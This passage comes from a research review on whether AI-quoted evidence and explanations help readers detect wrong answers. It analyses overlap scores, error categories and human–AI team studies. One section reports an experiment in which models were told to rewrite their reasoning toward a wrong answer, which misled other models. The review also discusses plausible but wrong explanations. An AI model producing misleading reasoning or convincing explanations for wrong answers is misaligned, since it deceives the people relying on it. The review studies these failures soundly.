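The problem also affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that more errors come from imprecise evidence than from incomplete evidence. Elbakian and Carton describe this as a positive sign for systems built on quotations. On SciFact and WikiAttack, however, much of the imprecision may come from quotations for items that have no gold evidence. Reporting scores separately for items with and without gold evidence would show whether it does.

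### Datasets where every answer has evidence

Evidence Inference doesn't have this problem, because annotators also quoted text in support of "no significant difference". GPT-4's F1 on this dataset falls from 0.62 for right answers to 0.38 for wrong ones. Recall falls even more, from 0.62 to 0.33. This suggests that the model often used the wrong part of the article, which is the kind of failure overlap scores are supposed to detect.

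The comparison uses only 20 wrong answers and leaves out the 40% of items on which GPT-4 failed to quote anything real. The difference is still significant at the 0.005 level, but its size for other models or samples of articles is much less certain.

A difference in averages also doesn't show how reliably low overlap would signal a wrong answer, because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. Counts elsewhere in the paper allow a rough estimate. GPT-4's quotations had low recall on 50 of the 179 items, and 11 of those 50 answers (22%) were wrong. Among the other 129, the error rate was 6% or 7%, depending on which of the paper's totals is right. Answers with low recall were therefore about three times as likely to be wrong. But someone who rejected all 50 would reject 39 right answers along with the 11 wrong ones, and would need the gold rationales to know which answers had low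 recall.

On MultiRC, too, a wrong label can't lower the overlap score by itself. F1 falls from 0.71 for correct answers to 0.59 for wrong ones, and precision falls from 0.84 to 0.63. This is also evidence of a real but weaker link between wrong answers and poor overlap. An average F1 of 0.59 is respectable, so many of GPT-4's wrong answers must have come with quotations that overlapped well with the gold sentences.

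These models are old: the version of GPT-4 used for three of the datasets dates from June 2023, Elbakian and Carton published their results in April 2025, and both companies have since released several generations of models. Newer models may quote more reliably, so fewer items would be discarded. They may also make fewer errors from relying on the wrong passage, so a larger share of the remaining errors would be subtle misinterpretations. Overlap would then be a worse guide to correctness, even though both overlap and accuracy had improved.

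### True and convincing explanations

Free-text explanations can't be scored by comparing marked passages, so researchers have looked for other signs of a bad explanation. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) uses two. An explanation is factual if it is grounded in the input, and consistent if it leads to the model's answer. One test used HotpotQA questions with misleading paragraphs added. One question was how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, named the right manga but said it has 64 chapters, which is the number given in the text for a different title. The explanation is consistent because it leads to the answer 64, but it isn't factual.

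Ye and Durrett judged 250 of these explanations themselves. Their percentages imply the following counts for the condition in which InstructGPT explained before answering:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual explanation | 152 | 47 |
| Nonfactual explanation | 3 | 48 |

A false statement in the explanation strongly predicted a wrong answer, since 48 of the 51 answers that came with one were wrong. A factual explanation was much weaker evidence that the answer was right. Of the 199 answers with factual explanations, 47 were wrong, about half of all the errors. Errors are unusually common here because Ye and Durrett chose a balanced mix of questions that InstructGPT tended to get right and questions it tended to get wrong.

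Checking for consistency catches only some of the remaining errors. The percentages imply that at least 28 of the 95 wrong answers came with explanations that were both factual and consistent. This can happen when an explanation is grounded in one of the misleading paragraphs and its reasoning leads to the wrong answer, so a reader who checked it against that paragraph would find nothing wrong.

The order of answer and explanation made a large difference in a simpler test, which used artificial questions such as which person in a list hangs out with a student. When InstructGPT answered first, 90% of its responses paired a factual explanation with a right answer or a nonfactual explanation with a wrong one. When it explained first, only 67% did. The reason seems to be that its explanations were more consistent with its answers when it answered first. In that order, 95% of the explanations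 led to the answer, so an explanation for a wrong answer almost always had to include something false. When it explained first, only 65% led to the answer, and the model often stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow.

On e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, consistency did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. InstructGPT's explanations were consistent 98.8% of the time, but its answers were right only 62% of the time. Consistency matched correctness in 62% of cases, the same as trusting every answer would achieve.

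These results are not especially encouraging for quotations. A verbatim quotation can't misstate the source, so readers lose the most useful warning sign that Ye and Durrett found. That accuracy is an advantage in most ways, but it leaves readers to notice either that the quotation doesn't support the answer or that it comes from the wrong place. Both are harder than comparing a statement with the text.

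Ye and Durrett also built an automatic check that doesn't require gold explanations. For each sentence of the explanation, it finds the input paragraph that shares the most words with it and calculates what share of the sentence's words appear there. The explanation's score is that of its lowest-scoring sentence. They combined this score with the model's confidence to rank its answers by trustworthiness. With 64 labelled examples, a measure of how well the ranking separates right from wrong answers rose from 64.4 to 68.8 out of 100. The gain is modest, and they call word overlap a weak signal. In the manga example, the explanation is false even though nearly all its words are in the text. But the score uses only information available when the model answers a new question.

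Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *ZARA*, asked whether a plausible explanation implies a correct answer. They trained a model with about 3 billion parameters on four tasks: spotting nonsensical sentences, spotting offensive posts, judging pairs of sentences and answering commonsense questions. Annotators saw the input, the answer and the explanation, and rated on a four-point scale how well the explanation justified the answer. On all four tasks, answers with plausible explanations were much more likely to be right than answers with implausible ones.

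Plausibility ratings are closer to verification than overlap is, because the annotators had no gold explanation. But most of the tasks are easy for people. Someone who reads "I drove my computer to the gas station" can tell without an explanation that the sentence is nonsense, and will find any defence of it implausible. The ratings may partly reflect the annotators' own answers. They were also rather subjective, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.36 and 0.60.

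Chen and colleagues give an example of a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. The question is where Danny might be if he needs to catch a flight but stays in an object made for humans to relax in. The correct answer is "bed", but the model chose "couch" and explained that a couch is an object made for humans to relax in. A reader would probably struggle to reject this explanation, and it isn't clear that they should.

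They expected such cases to be rare because a wrong answer should be harder to justify convincingly than a right one. That is reasonable for a small model whose mistakes are often silly. A more capable model writes more fluently and makes less obvious mistakes, so its wrong answers may come with much better explanations.

They then replaced the annotators with language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models didn't have the correct answers or gold explanations either. The predictions they rated highly were more accurate than a random selection, and the ones they rated lowest were the least accurate. An answer and its explanation can therefore contain information that a program, at least, can use to judge whether the answer is correct.

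Some studies of free-text explanations score them in a way that guarantees a link with correctness. Palaskar, Bhagia and colleagues (2022), in *On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning*, tested models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. They scored each explanation by its automatically measured similarity to human-written ones, but set the score to zero whenever the answer was wrong. They collected human ratings of plausibility only for items the model had answered correctly. Both choices follow earlier work and are sensible for comparing models, since a good explanation of a wrong answer is of little use. But the similarity scores would correlate with correctness regardless of the explanations' content, much as empty gold rationales can produce a correlation on SciFact and WikiAttack.

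### Chains of reasoning from newer models

More recent work has examined whether better displayed reasoning comes with more accurate answers. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) had four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-reasoning, write chains of reasoning for five sets of questions. They gave each chain to ten smaller models and counted how often these reached the same answer as the original model. They call this share "verifiability", although it measures agreement, so a shared wrong answer counts as a success.

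They then ranked the four models by accuracy and by verifiability, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the number of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rankings agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Tau averages 0.20 over the five datasets.

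Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that verifiability doesn't correlate with accuracy, but four models are too few to show this with much confidence. They also compare models with each other, not right and wrong answers from the same model. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than Phi-4-reasoning (94% against 81%), but its reasoning chains were less verifiable (80 against 88). Each model's wrong answers could still come with less verifiable chains than its right ones.

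*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar case, an experiment in which an additional training reward improved two measures of reasoning quality while accuracy stayed about the same.

 The comparison is again between averages, so it leaves open whether better reasoning goes with right answers on individual questions.

*VeriCoT* (2025) does compare individual answers. A program translates each step of a chain into formal logic and checks whether the step is grounded in the premises and free of contradictions. Answers whose chains passed were right more often than the model's answers overall. Like the automatic checks in ZARA, this shows that a program can extract information about correctness from a chain, but not that a person reading the chain would.

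In later experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues told models to alter their reasoning so that it led to a wrong answer, then gave the altered reasoning to models that had answered the question correctly on their own. It made these models switch to a wrong answer 49% of the time on GSM8K and 28% of the time on a set of science questions. A larger model was not reliably harder to mislead, since Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) did worse than Phi-4 (14 billion) on every set of questions.

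## Right evidence with a wrong answer, and the reverse

Average overlap scores don't show how often a model quotes the evidence annotators chose but gives the wrong answer, or how often it answers correctly but quotes something else. One SciFact claim can illustrate all four combinations of right or wrong answer and matching or non-matching quotation. The claim is that gene expression hardly varies across genetically identical cells, and the sentence annotators chose as evidence, which is about phenotypes, contradicts it.

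| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The model answers "contradicts" and quotes the phenotype sentence. The reader can see that the quotation fits the answer. | The model answers "contradicts" and quotes another sentence. If that sentence also reports differences between the cells, the reader can accept the answer. If it is irrelevant, the reader may reject a right answer. |
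| Wrong answer | The model answers "supports" and quotes the phenotype sentence. The reader can catch the mistake, but only by reading the sentence and knowing what a phenotype is. | The model answers "supports" and quotes a sentence that sounds relevant, or answers "no information" and quotes nothing. The reader may have to read the whole abstract to find the mistake. |

Low overlap is a good sign of a wrong answer only if the top-right and bottom-left combinations are rare.

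It is not rare for a model to quote the right evidence and answer wrongly, or to quote the wrong evidence and answer correctly. Elbakian and Carton publish breakdowns that let readers count GPT-4's answers of each kind when it quoted evidence before answering. Overlap here means recall, the share of the gold evidence that the model quoted. The paper gives no cut-off between low and high recall.

| Dataset | Right, high recall | Right, low recall | Wrong, high recall | Wrong, low recall | Error rate (high recall, low recall) |
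|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 194 | 55 | 38 | 12 | 16%, 18% |
| WikiAttack | 213 | 10 | 72 | 5 | 25%, 33% |
| MultiRC | 181 | 72 | 26 | 15 | 13%, 17% |
| HealthFC | 93 | 106 | 11 | 44 | 11%, 29% |
| Evidence Inference | 120 | 39 | 8 | 11 | 6%, 22% |

Over the five datasets, 64% of the wrong answers had high recall, and 76% of the answers with low recall were right. (The paper's breakdown omits one wrong answer on Evidence Inference.) On SciFact, the error rate was almost the same for low and high recall, although average F1 was far lower for wrong answers. On HealthFC, average F1 hardly differed between right and wrong answers, but answers with low recall were almost three times as likely to be wrong as those with high recall. Whether overlap looks like a useful warning depends a good deal on which measure and cut-off researchers choose.

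In *FinRCA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial AI systems, an even larger share of right answers came with incomplete evidence. Excluding technical failures, the model gave 254 right answers with incomplete evidence and 64 with sufficient evidence. It was wrong in 27% of the cases with incomplete evidence and 19% of those with sufficient evidence. These figures concern the evidence the model received, not the evidence it quoted.

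### How the errors divide

Elbakian and Carton sort GPT-4's wrong answers by two criteria: whether it had quoted the gold evidence, and whether it answered correctly in a separate run in which they supplied the gold evidence along with the document. This gives four categories:

- Missed evidence: GPT-4 quoted little of the gold evidence, but answered correctly when given it.
- Confounding evidence: GPT-4 quoted the gold evidence and was wrong, but answered correctly when given the gold evidence. Elbakian and Carton infer that other passages had misled it.
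- Misinterpretation: GPT-4 quoted the gold evidence and was still wrong when given it.
- Unexplained: GPT-4 quoted little of the gold evidence and was still wrong when given it.

GPT-4 at first quoted nothing for the claim about identical cells, which looks like a case of missed evidence. When given only the phenotype sentence, it correctly answered "contradicts".

| Dataset | Missed evidence | Confounding evidence | Misinterpretation | Unexplained |
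|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5 (10%) | 30 (60%) | 8 (16%) | 7 (14%) |
| WikiAttack | 0 (0%) | 26 (34%) | 46 (60%) | 5 (6%) |
| MultiRC | 5 (12%) | 9 (22%) | 17 (41%) | 10 (24%) |
| HealthFC | 40 (73%) | 7 (13%) | 4 (7%) | 4 (7%) |
| Evidence Inference | 5 (26%) | 3 (16%) | 5 (26%) | 6 (32%) |

HealthFC provides the clearest case of a model that could use the evidence but didn't find it. Better search within the document would probably fix many of these errors. Until then, readers have no sign that a more important passage is missing. Gemini 1.5 Pro also missed evidence most often on HealthFC (44% of its errors), but another 35% were unexplained, so supplying the evidence helped it less.

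The categories are based on the assumption that the supplied evidence caused any change in the answer. But Elbakian and Carton ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds randomness, so some answers might have changed anyway. They don't report a control in which they simply asked again.

In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, Diehl and Lim (2026) tested two small models from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, on questions that require several paragraphs of evidence. Of 6,000 answers, 2,758 did not exactly match the reference answer. In 1,510 of these cases, the model had read every paragraph that annotators marked as necessary. In the other 1,248, it had missed at least one. When Diehl and Lim added the missing paragraphs and asked again, the new answer matched exactly in 27% of cases, compared with 1% in a control where they asked again without adding anything.

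Missing evidence therefore caused some of the errors, but almost three-quarters of the answers still didn't match exactly when the evidence was supplied. Some of those may be correct answers worded differently. The balance between the two kinds of failure also varied greatly between datasets. Haiku had read all the necessary paragraphs for 92% of its inexact answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 37% on MuSiQue.

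### Whether an empty list gives the answer away

The 60% figures are for SciFact and WikiAttack, the two datasets in which many items have no gold evidence. If Elbakian and Carton scored recall as 1 on those items, as their averages suggest, then every false alarm counts as a case in which GPT-4 found the gold evidence. When they later gave the model the gold evidence, they had none to give for these items, and the model may have inferred the answer from the absence of evidence.

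The published prompts make this plausible. In the prompt that gives GPT-4 only the gold evidence, the phenotype sentence takes the place of the document. For a "no information" claim, that space would presumably be empty, as it would be in the two solved examples with that label. Another prompt shows GPT-4 returning the "no information" label with an empty list of evidence. But the error categories depend on a different, unpublished prompt that gives both the document and the gold evidence, so we can only infer that it reveals the label.

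The SciFact scores also support this. GPT-4's 50 wrong answers have an average F1 of 0.11, so their F1 scores add up to less than 6. Even if the other 20 answers all scored zero, the 30 "confounding evidence" answers could average only about 0.19. If those 30 quoted all the gold evidence along with misleading passages, an F1 of 0.19 would mean a precision of about 0.11, so GPT-4 would have quoted roughly nine times as much text as the annotators marked. In a short abstract, that could be nearly the whole text.

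More likely, most of the 30 were false alarms on "no information" claims, which GPT-4 corrected when it received an empty list. "Confounding evidence" would be a misleading name for these errors, because there was no gold evidence for the model to confuse with other text.

On WikiAttack, the empty list seems to have been a weaker clue when GPT-4 could also see the comment. GPT-4 remained wrong on 51 of its 77 errors when it had both the comment and the gold evidence. With the gold evidence alone, it was wrong on only 25 of all 300 comments, so at least 26 of those 51 answers must have become right. That doesn't show that GPT-4 can interpret the evidence, since the evidence list was empty for most harmless comments.

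This also changes how to interpret the 46 "misinterpretation" errors. If most of them were false alarms, GPT-4 had quoted harmless words as an attack, as in the barbecue example, rather than finding the right evidence and misreading it. A moderator might well catch such a mistake, but not because of high recall.

### Low overlap without a mistake

Elbakian and Carton also ask why GPT-4 misses gold evidence. For every answer with low recall, right or wrong, they delete the gold evidence from the document. Unlike DeYoung and colleagues' deletion test for faithfulness, this one removes the annotators' passages and checks whether the answer is right. If GPT-4 answers correctly both with the gold evidence supplied and with it deleted, Elbakian and Carton infer that the document contains other usable evidence.

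| Dataset | Answers with low recall | Right both ways | Right only with gold evidence supplied | Right after deletion (low-recall items, all items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 50 | 38 (76%) | 8 (16%) | 76%, 72% |
| HealthFC | 150 | 97 (65%) | 45 (30%) | 69%, 68% |
| MultiRC | 87 | 52 (60%) | 19 (22%) | 64%, 66% |
| SciFact | 67 | 34 (51%) | 25 (37%) | 52%, 63% |
| WikiAttack | 15 | 2 (13%) | 7 (47%) | 33%, 53% |

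The high figure for Evidence Inference makes sense because medical articles often report their main result in the abstract, the results section and the discussion, so the model can easily quote a different passage from the one the annotator marked. The low figure for WikiAttack is also plausible, since annotators were supposed to mark every personal attack, and deleting the marked text should leave little evidence of one. The WikiAttack figure is a rough estimate, though, because it comes from only 15 cases.

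A model can answer correctly after the marked sentences are deleted without relying on another passage. Carton and colleagues expect the marked sentences in MultiRC to be comprehensive, because answering the question requires them. GPT-4 was still right 64% of the time after deletion, though random guessing would be right about half the time. On the medical datasets, it may have known some answers from its training. Elbakian and Carton didn't test the model on the question alone, so they can't separate guessing and prior knowledge from use of the remaining text.

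*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on HotpotQA questions. Their answer F1 scores were 0.24 to 0.30 without any passages and 0.77 to 0.80 with the gold evidence. On artificial questions, where background knowledge was of no use, they scored almost zero without passages. For some groups of comparison questions, the gold evidence didn't raise scores at all. Researchers can therefore mistake a model's background knowledge for use of the evidence. Because annotations can be incomplete, they can also conclude that a model missed the evidence when it quoted other good evidence.

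The deletion test doesn't check the quotation that the reader sees, either. It can show that the rest of the document is enough for GPT-4 to answer correctly, but the model may have quoted an irrelevant part of it. A more direct test would give only the quoted passages to a person or another model and ask whether they support the answer.

Elbakian and Carton conclude that models mostly miss gold evidence when other usable evidence is present. The last column of the table weakens this explanation. On Evidence Inference, HealthFC and MultiRC, GPT-4 was about as likely to be right after deletion on the low-recall items as on all items. Redundant evidence may make many of the misses harmless, but it doesn't seem to explain why they happened on those items in particular. (The comparison is less useful for SciFact and WikiAttack, where many items have no gold evidence to delete.)

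### Whether misread evidence is easier to correct

Elbakian and Carton argue that it is better for a model to find the right evidence and misread it than to miss it, because misreading is "more correctable via prompting or human inspection". Their optimism about verification rests partly on this claim.

Their own categories don't fit well with the claim about prompting. They classed an error as "misinterpretation" if it remained when they gave GPT-4 the gold evidence, and attributed it to missed or confounding evidence if the gold evidence fixed it. Other kinds of prompting, such as asking the model to reconsider, might still work, but the evidence for that is mixed.

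*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) describes errors in which the model had the correct evidence but chose a wrong answer that also had some support. An automated check that prompted the model to cite evidence or revise its answer repaired 3 of 12 such errors. In a control test, the check also revised 19 of 58 correct answers and made 11 of them wrong. A second method, which listed possible answers without seeing the original one, repaired none of 9 errors.

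Diehl and Lim had more success by having the model answer again from the question and the text it had collected, without its earlier reasoning. In a version of HotpotQA that required searching Wikipedia, this turned 254 of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers into exact matches, while 33 that had been exact matches no longer were. For Haiku, the figures were 55 and 20. Some of these answers may have changed only in wording.

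Elbakian and Carton did not test the claim about human inspection, but one of Diehl and Lim's examples shows why the claim is attractive. GPT-4.1 Mini had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham, using a method that lets it retry after reflecting on its failures. It had the facts that Eleanor de Bohun was his mother and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister, but it answered "Eleanor" in all five attempts. Anyone who carefully read those two facts beside the answer would see the mistake.

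But a hurried reader might take the passage as confirmation, because it is genuine, is about the right family and contains the name in the answer. An irrelevant quotation would give some readers a reason to be suspicious. When the quotation is well chosen, readers have to work out what it implies and compare that with the answer to catch the error. This is harder when the passage is a set of trial results and the model has confused "significantly decreased" with "no significant difference".

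You also can't tell from an overlap score how a model went wrong. Xia used a rule that counted a wrong answer with substantially overlapping evidence as a failure to combine the evidence. Two people, one of them Xia, then labelled 300 failed answers without seeing the rule's labels. The rule put 74 answers in this category, but the final human labels put only 16 there. In 110 cases, the people decided that the evidence supported the correct answer but the model had given the wrong value, name or format. They agreed on only 213 of the 300 answers before settling their differences. A wrong number may be easy to spot beside the passage that contains the right one, while a faulty inference from two passages may not be. Elbakian and Carton's "misinterpretation" category could include both kinds of error.

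## What a reader can learn from a rationale without the annotations

Readers don't have the gold rationale, so low overlap can help them only if they can see a problem in the quotation itself. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the model answers "yes" and quotes a sentence about how the researchers recruited their patients. The doctor can see that the quotation is irrelevant. But suppose the model instead quotes a fall in blood pressure among patients under 50, while the annotators marked a sentence reporting no effect in the trial as a whole. The overlap is just as low, but the doctor would have to read more of the article to find the problem. Wrong answers can therefore come with low overlap (link 2) even when readers can't use the rationale to tell right answers from wrong ones (link 3).

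### A worked example

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and overlap is low for 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. These numbers are invented, but the percentages are close to those Elbakian and Carton report for GPT-4 on Evidence Inference, where recall was low for 58% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones.

Someone with the gold rationales could flag every answer with low overlap. Of the 360 flagged answers, 120 (33%) would be wrong, compared with 20% of all answers.

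A reader without the gold rationales has to judge overlap by how the quotation looks. Suppose they notice low overlap half the time and mistake high overlap for low 20% of the time, perhaps because the quotation is technical or awkwardly worded. They then doubt 308 answers, of which 76 are wrong.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low overlap | 120 | 240 | 33% |
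| High overlap | 80 | 560 | 13% |
| Reader doubts the answer | 76 | 232 | 25% |
| Reader doesn't doubt it | 124 | 568 | 18% |

The reader doubts 38% of the wrong answers and 29% of the right ones. This difference is the product of two others:

P(doubt | wrong) − P(doubt | right) = (0.6 − 0.3) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09

The first bracket measures how strongly overlap is linked to correctness, which researchers measure with annotations. The second measures how well the reader can detect low overlap. If the reader doubts quotations with high and low overlap equally, the second bracket is zero, and their doubts identify wrong answers no better than chance, however strongly overlap is linked to correctness.

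The calculation assumes that a reader's doubt depends only on overlap, so they are equally likely to doubt a low-overlap quotation whether the answer is right or wrong. That could be too optimistic, because a passage that misled the model may mislead a person too. If the reader doubts low-overlap quotations 30% of the time when the answer is wrong but 55% of the time when it is right, only 18% of the answers they doubt are wrong, a smaller share than if they picked answers at random.

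It could also be too pessimistic. An attentive reader may notice that a well-chosen quotation contradicts the answer. If they doubt half of the 80 wrong answers with high overlap, instead of a fifth, the share of doubted answers that are wrong rises from 25% to 30%. We can't tell from overlap scores which of these readers is more realistic.

Even a useful doubt is rarely a good reason to reject an answer. If the original reader rejects every answer they doubt, they judge 644 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but they would judge 800 correctly by accepting everything. Rejecting the doubted answers makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

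A better response is to read the document. If reading it always reveals whether the answer is right, a reader who checks the 308 doubted answers will find 76 errors, compared with about 62 if they check 308 answers at random. Experiments that force people to accept or reject each answer can miss this benefit. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, avoided this problem by also letting participants choose to do more research.

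### Where the correlation comes from

On MultiRC, the difference between GPT-4's average F1 for right answers (0.71) and wrong ones (0.59) is statistically significant, but a reader could learn little from it about a single answer. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, a randomly chosen wrong answer would score lower than a randomly chosen right one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Real scores must lie between 0 and 1, so they can't follow a bell curve exactly, but the two groups probably overlap a lot.

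The correlation may also come from question difficulty. Long documents make it harder to find the right passage and harder to answer correctly, so low overlap and wrong answers can occur together even if neither causes the other. In the following invented example, overlap and correctness are correlated across all documents, but not within the short documents or within the long ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Low overlap among wrong answers | Low overlap among right answers |
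|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short documents | 50 | 450 | 10 (20%) | 90 (20%) |
| Long documents | 150 | 350 | 90 (60%) | 210 (60%) |
| All documents | 200 | 800 | 100 (50%) | 300 (38%) |

Here, 25% of answers with low overlap are wrong, compared with 30% of answers about long documents. Document length is therefore a better warning sign than overlap, and readers can see it without the annotations. Elbakian and Carton compare right and wrong answers within each dataset, which controls for differences between datasets but not for differences in difficulty between items in the same dataset.

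If a model tends to quote poorly when it is unsure of its answer, showing its confidence as a percentage might warn the reader just as well as the rationale. To find out whether rationales add anything, researchers would have to compare answers the model gave with equal confidence. When Ye and Durrett combined an explanation's word overlap with the model's confidence, the improvement was modest.

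Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a more general result. They imagine an ideal reasoner who has the whole document and the model's answer, knows how often each combination of evidence goes with each truth, and always makes the best decision. If the explanation is computed from the document and the answer, showing it can't improve this reasoner's expected score:

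best score with document, answer and explanation = best score with document and answer

An ideal reasoner could work out everything in the explanation from the information they already have. For example, the words of a quotation are already in the document.

By the same logic, the model's answer is useless to an ideal reasoner who has everything the model had. The result therefore shows that an explanation can help people only by making up for human limits, such as not having time to read a long article or missing the crucial sentence. It doesn't show that explanations or models are useless to people. A quotation can help a hurried doctor a great deal if it directs them to the right paragraph.

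Guo, Ustun and Hullman also estimate how much an ideal reasoner could gain by combining people's own judgments with the explanations. When people had to decide whether reviews of beer and books were positive, the estimated gain was almost zero for nearly every type of explanation. Seeing the explanations changed people's accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In a task with deceptive hotel reviews, which people find much harder, highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by about 10 points. But highlighting random words raised it by about 7, so much of the gain may have had nothing to do with which words were highlighted.

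### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In one of their main examples, the model's answer is that a maze has a route to the exit, and its explanation is a line drawn along that route. Finding a route might take a person several minutes, but they can check in seconds that the line never crosses a wall.

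They compare this with NP-complete problems from computer science, which can be very hard to solve, although a correct "yes" comes with a certificate that is easy to check. For example, do any of the numbers 17, 24, 33, 38, 46 and 59 add up to 100? With six numbers you can find out by trial and error, but with hundreds the search can become enormous. If someone gives you the certificate "17, 24 and 59", you only have to add three numbers.

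Certificates of this kind can show that something is present but not that it is absent. If the model draws a path through a wall, that path is wrong, but there may still be another way out. One quoted sentence can establish that an abstract contradicts a claim, but no single quotation can establish that the abstract contains no relevant information. In content moderation, quoting an insult can justify removing a comment, but a reader needs the whole comment to confirm that it is harmless.

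An explanation may help even if it isn't enough to verify the answer. Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of the route would still save a person enough effort to be useful. But they expect a single complete route to be little help if the question is which of three exits is closest, because the person would need to see the shortest route to each exit to compare them. Many questions about documents also require comparison. For example, a passage showing that a drug reduced pain doesn't establish that it worked better than the alternatives.

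The same style of explanation can therefore work well for one task and badly for another. In the question about Einstein's birthplace, the highlighted sentence is enough to verify the answer if the reader trusts the biography. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that starts by praising the special effects, then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. A model wrongly labels the review positive and highlights positive phrases from it. A reader can't find the mistake from those phrases alone and has to read the review to the end.

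The film review illustrates the gap between links 2 and 3. Annotators would mark the complaints and the verdict as evidence that the review is negative, so highlighted praise would have an overlap score close to zero. That score would correctly indicate a wrong answer, but a reader looking at the highlights would see only plausible evidence for that answer.

Fok and Weld call this failure "plausible but wrong" and think it is common. The opposite failure is a right answer with a wrong explanation, which may lead the reader to reject the answer. Even a reader who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves them no time. Some explanations reveal an obvious flaw, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, but only a reader who knows where the lung is can see it. And some predictions, such as whether a defendant will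 reoffend, depend partly on chance and on facts that nobody has, so no explanation can fully verify them.

This is also why they give faithfulness so little weight in a single decision. A path through the maze is valid no matter how the model found it. They point out that people often reach an answer by intuition and construct a justification afterwards, and that justification can still be a good way to check the answer.

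### Evidence for the theory

To test their theory, Fok and Weld made a table with 29 entries from earlier studies. For each entry, they recorded whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and the model achieved complementary performance.

| | Entries |
|---|---|
| No verification and no complementary performance | 21 |
| Unclear | 3 |
| Verification and complementary performance | 5 |

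Without the unclear entries, the match is perfect. Someone picking 5 of the 26 entries at random would have about a 1 in 66,000 chance of picking exactly the 5 successes.

Hindsight is a bigger worry than luck. Fok and Weld already knew how the studies had turned out when they decided which explanations enable verification. Many of these decisions are judgment calls, and after a failure it is easy to conclude that the explanation must have been hard to check. In a fairer test, people would rate the explanations without seeing the results, or researchers would measure how quickly and accurately people can check answers with each one.

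The pattern could hold even if a few judgments changed. Suppose independent raters decided that two of the 21 failures did enable verification and that one of the five successes did not. Complementary performance would then occur in 4 of 6 cases with verification and 1 of 20 without it. That would still be a strong association, but it would contradict the claim that explanations help *only* if they enable verification. Zhu and colleagues note that work of this kind lacks a formal measure of whether justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

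Fok and Weld discuss older research on groups of people that offers some support. Psychologists found that on problems like mathematical puzzles, a group needed only one member who had the right answer and could demonstrate it to the others, provided the others knew enough to recognise a correct solution. Nobody can demonstrate the answer to a question of taste or judgment in this way. Explanations from models have worked mostly on tasks where the answer can be demonstrated, such as mazes and factual questions.

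*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments to test more broadly how often people and models complement each other. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23). Adding explanations made no significant difference.

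This fits the claim that explanations rarely lead to complementary performance. The analysis groups all kinds of explanation together, so it doesn't test whether verification explains the exceptions. It also suggests another reason some teams succeed. Teams outperformed both members when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time but people only 55%, and together they reached 69%, which is worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. A team can therefore outperform both the person and the AI without any rationale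 to verify, so a fair test of an explanation has to compare the same team with and without it.

Feedback may matter too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and checked whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. When participants saw explanations but got no feedback, teams did worse than their better member (g = −0.31). When participants got both, teams seemed to do better than their better member (g = 0.30), but the 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both.

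If feedback does help, this may be because people learn what a bad explanation looks like. Jacovi and Goldberg's coloured punctuation is an extreme case. It doesn't help people verify an answer, but they can learn to treat it as a warning once they find out which answers were wrong. This would be difficult in many real settings. For example, a moderator who wrongly removes a comment may never hear about the mistake.

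The coloured punctuation is also a problem for the strict form of Fok and Weld's theory. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that the theory ignores correlations between explanations, answers and the other information a person has, so an explanation can be valuable without revealing the truth. For instance, telling people that a model is unreliable can make them rely more on what they know, even though it doesn't verify any particular answer.

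Part of this disagreement is about the word "verify". Fok and Weld accept that partial verification can help. If this includes using any sign that an answer is more or less likely to be right, then learned warning signs count, but the theory becomes almost impossible to refute. The theory is testable if verification means checking the answer against evidence, and coloured punctuation would then be an exception to it.

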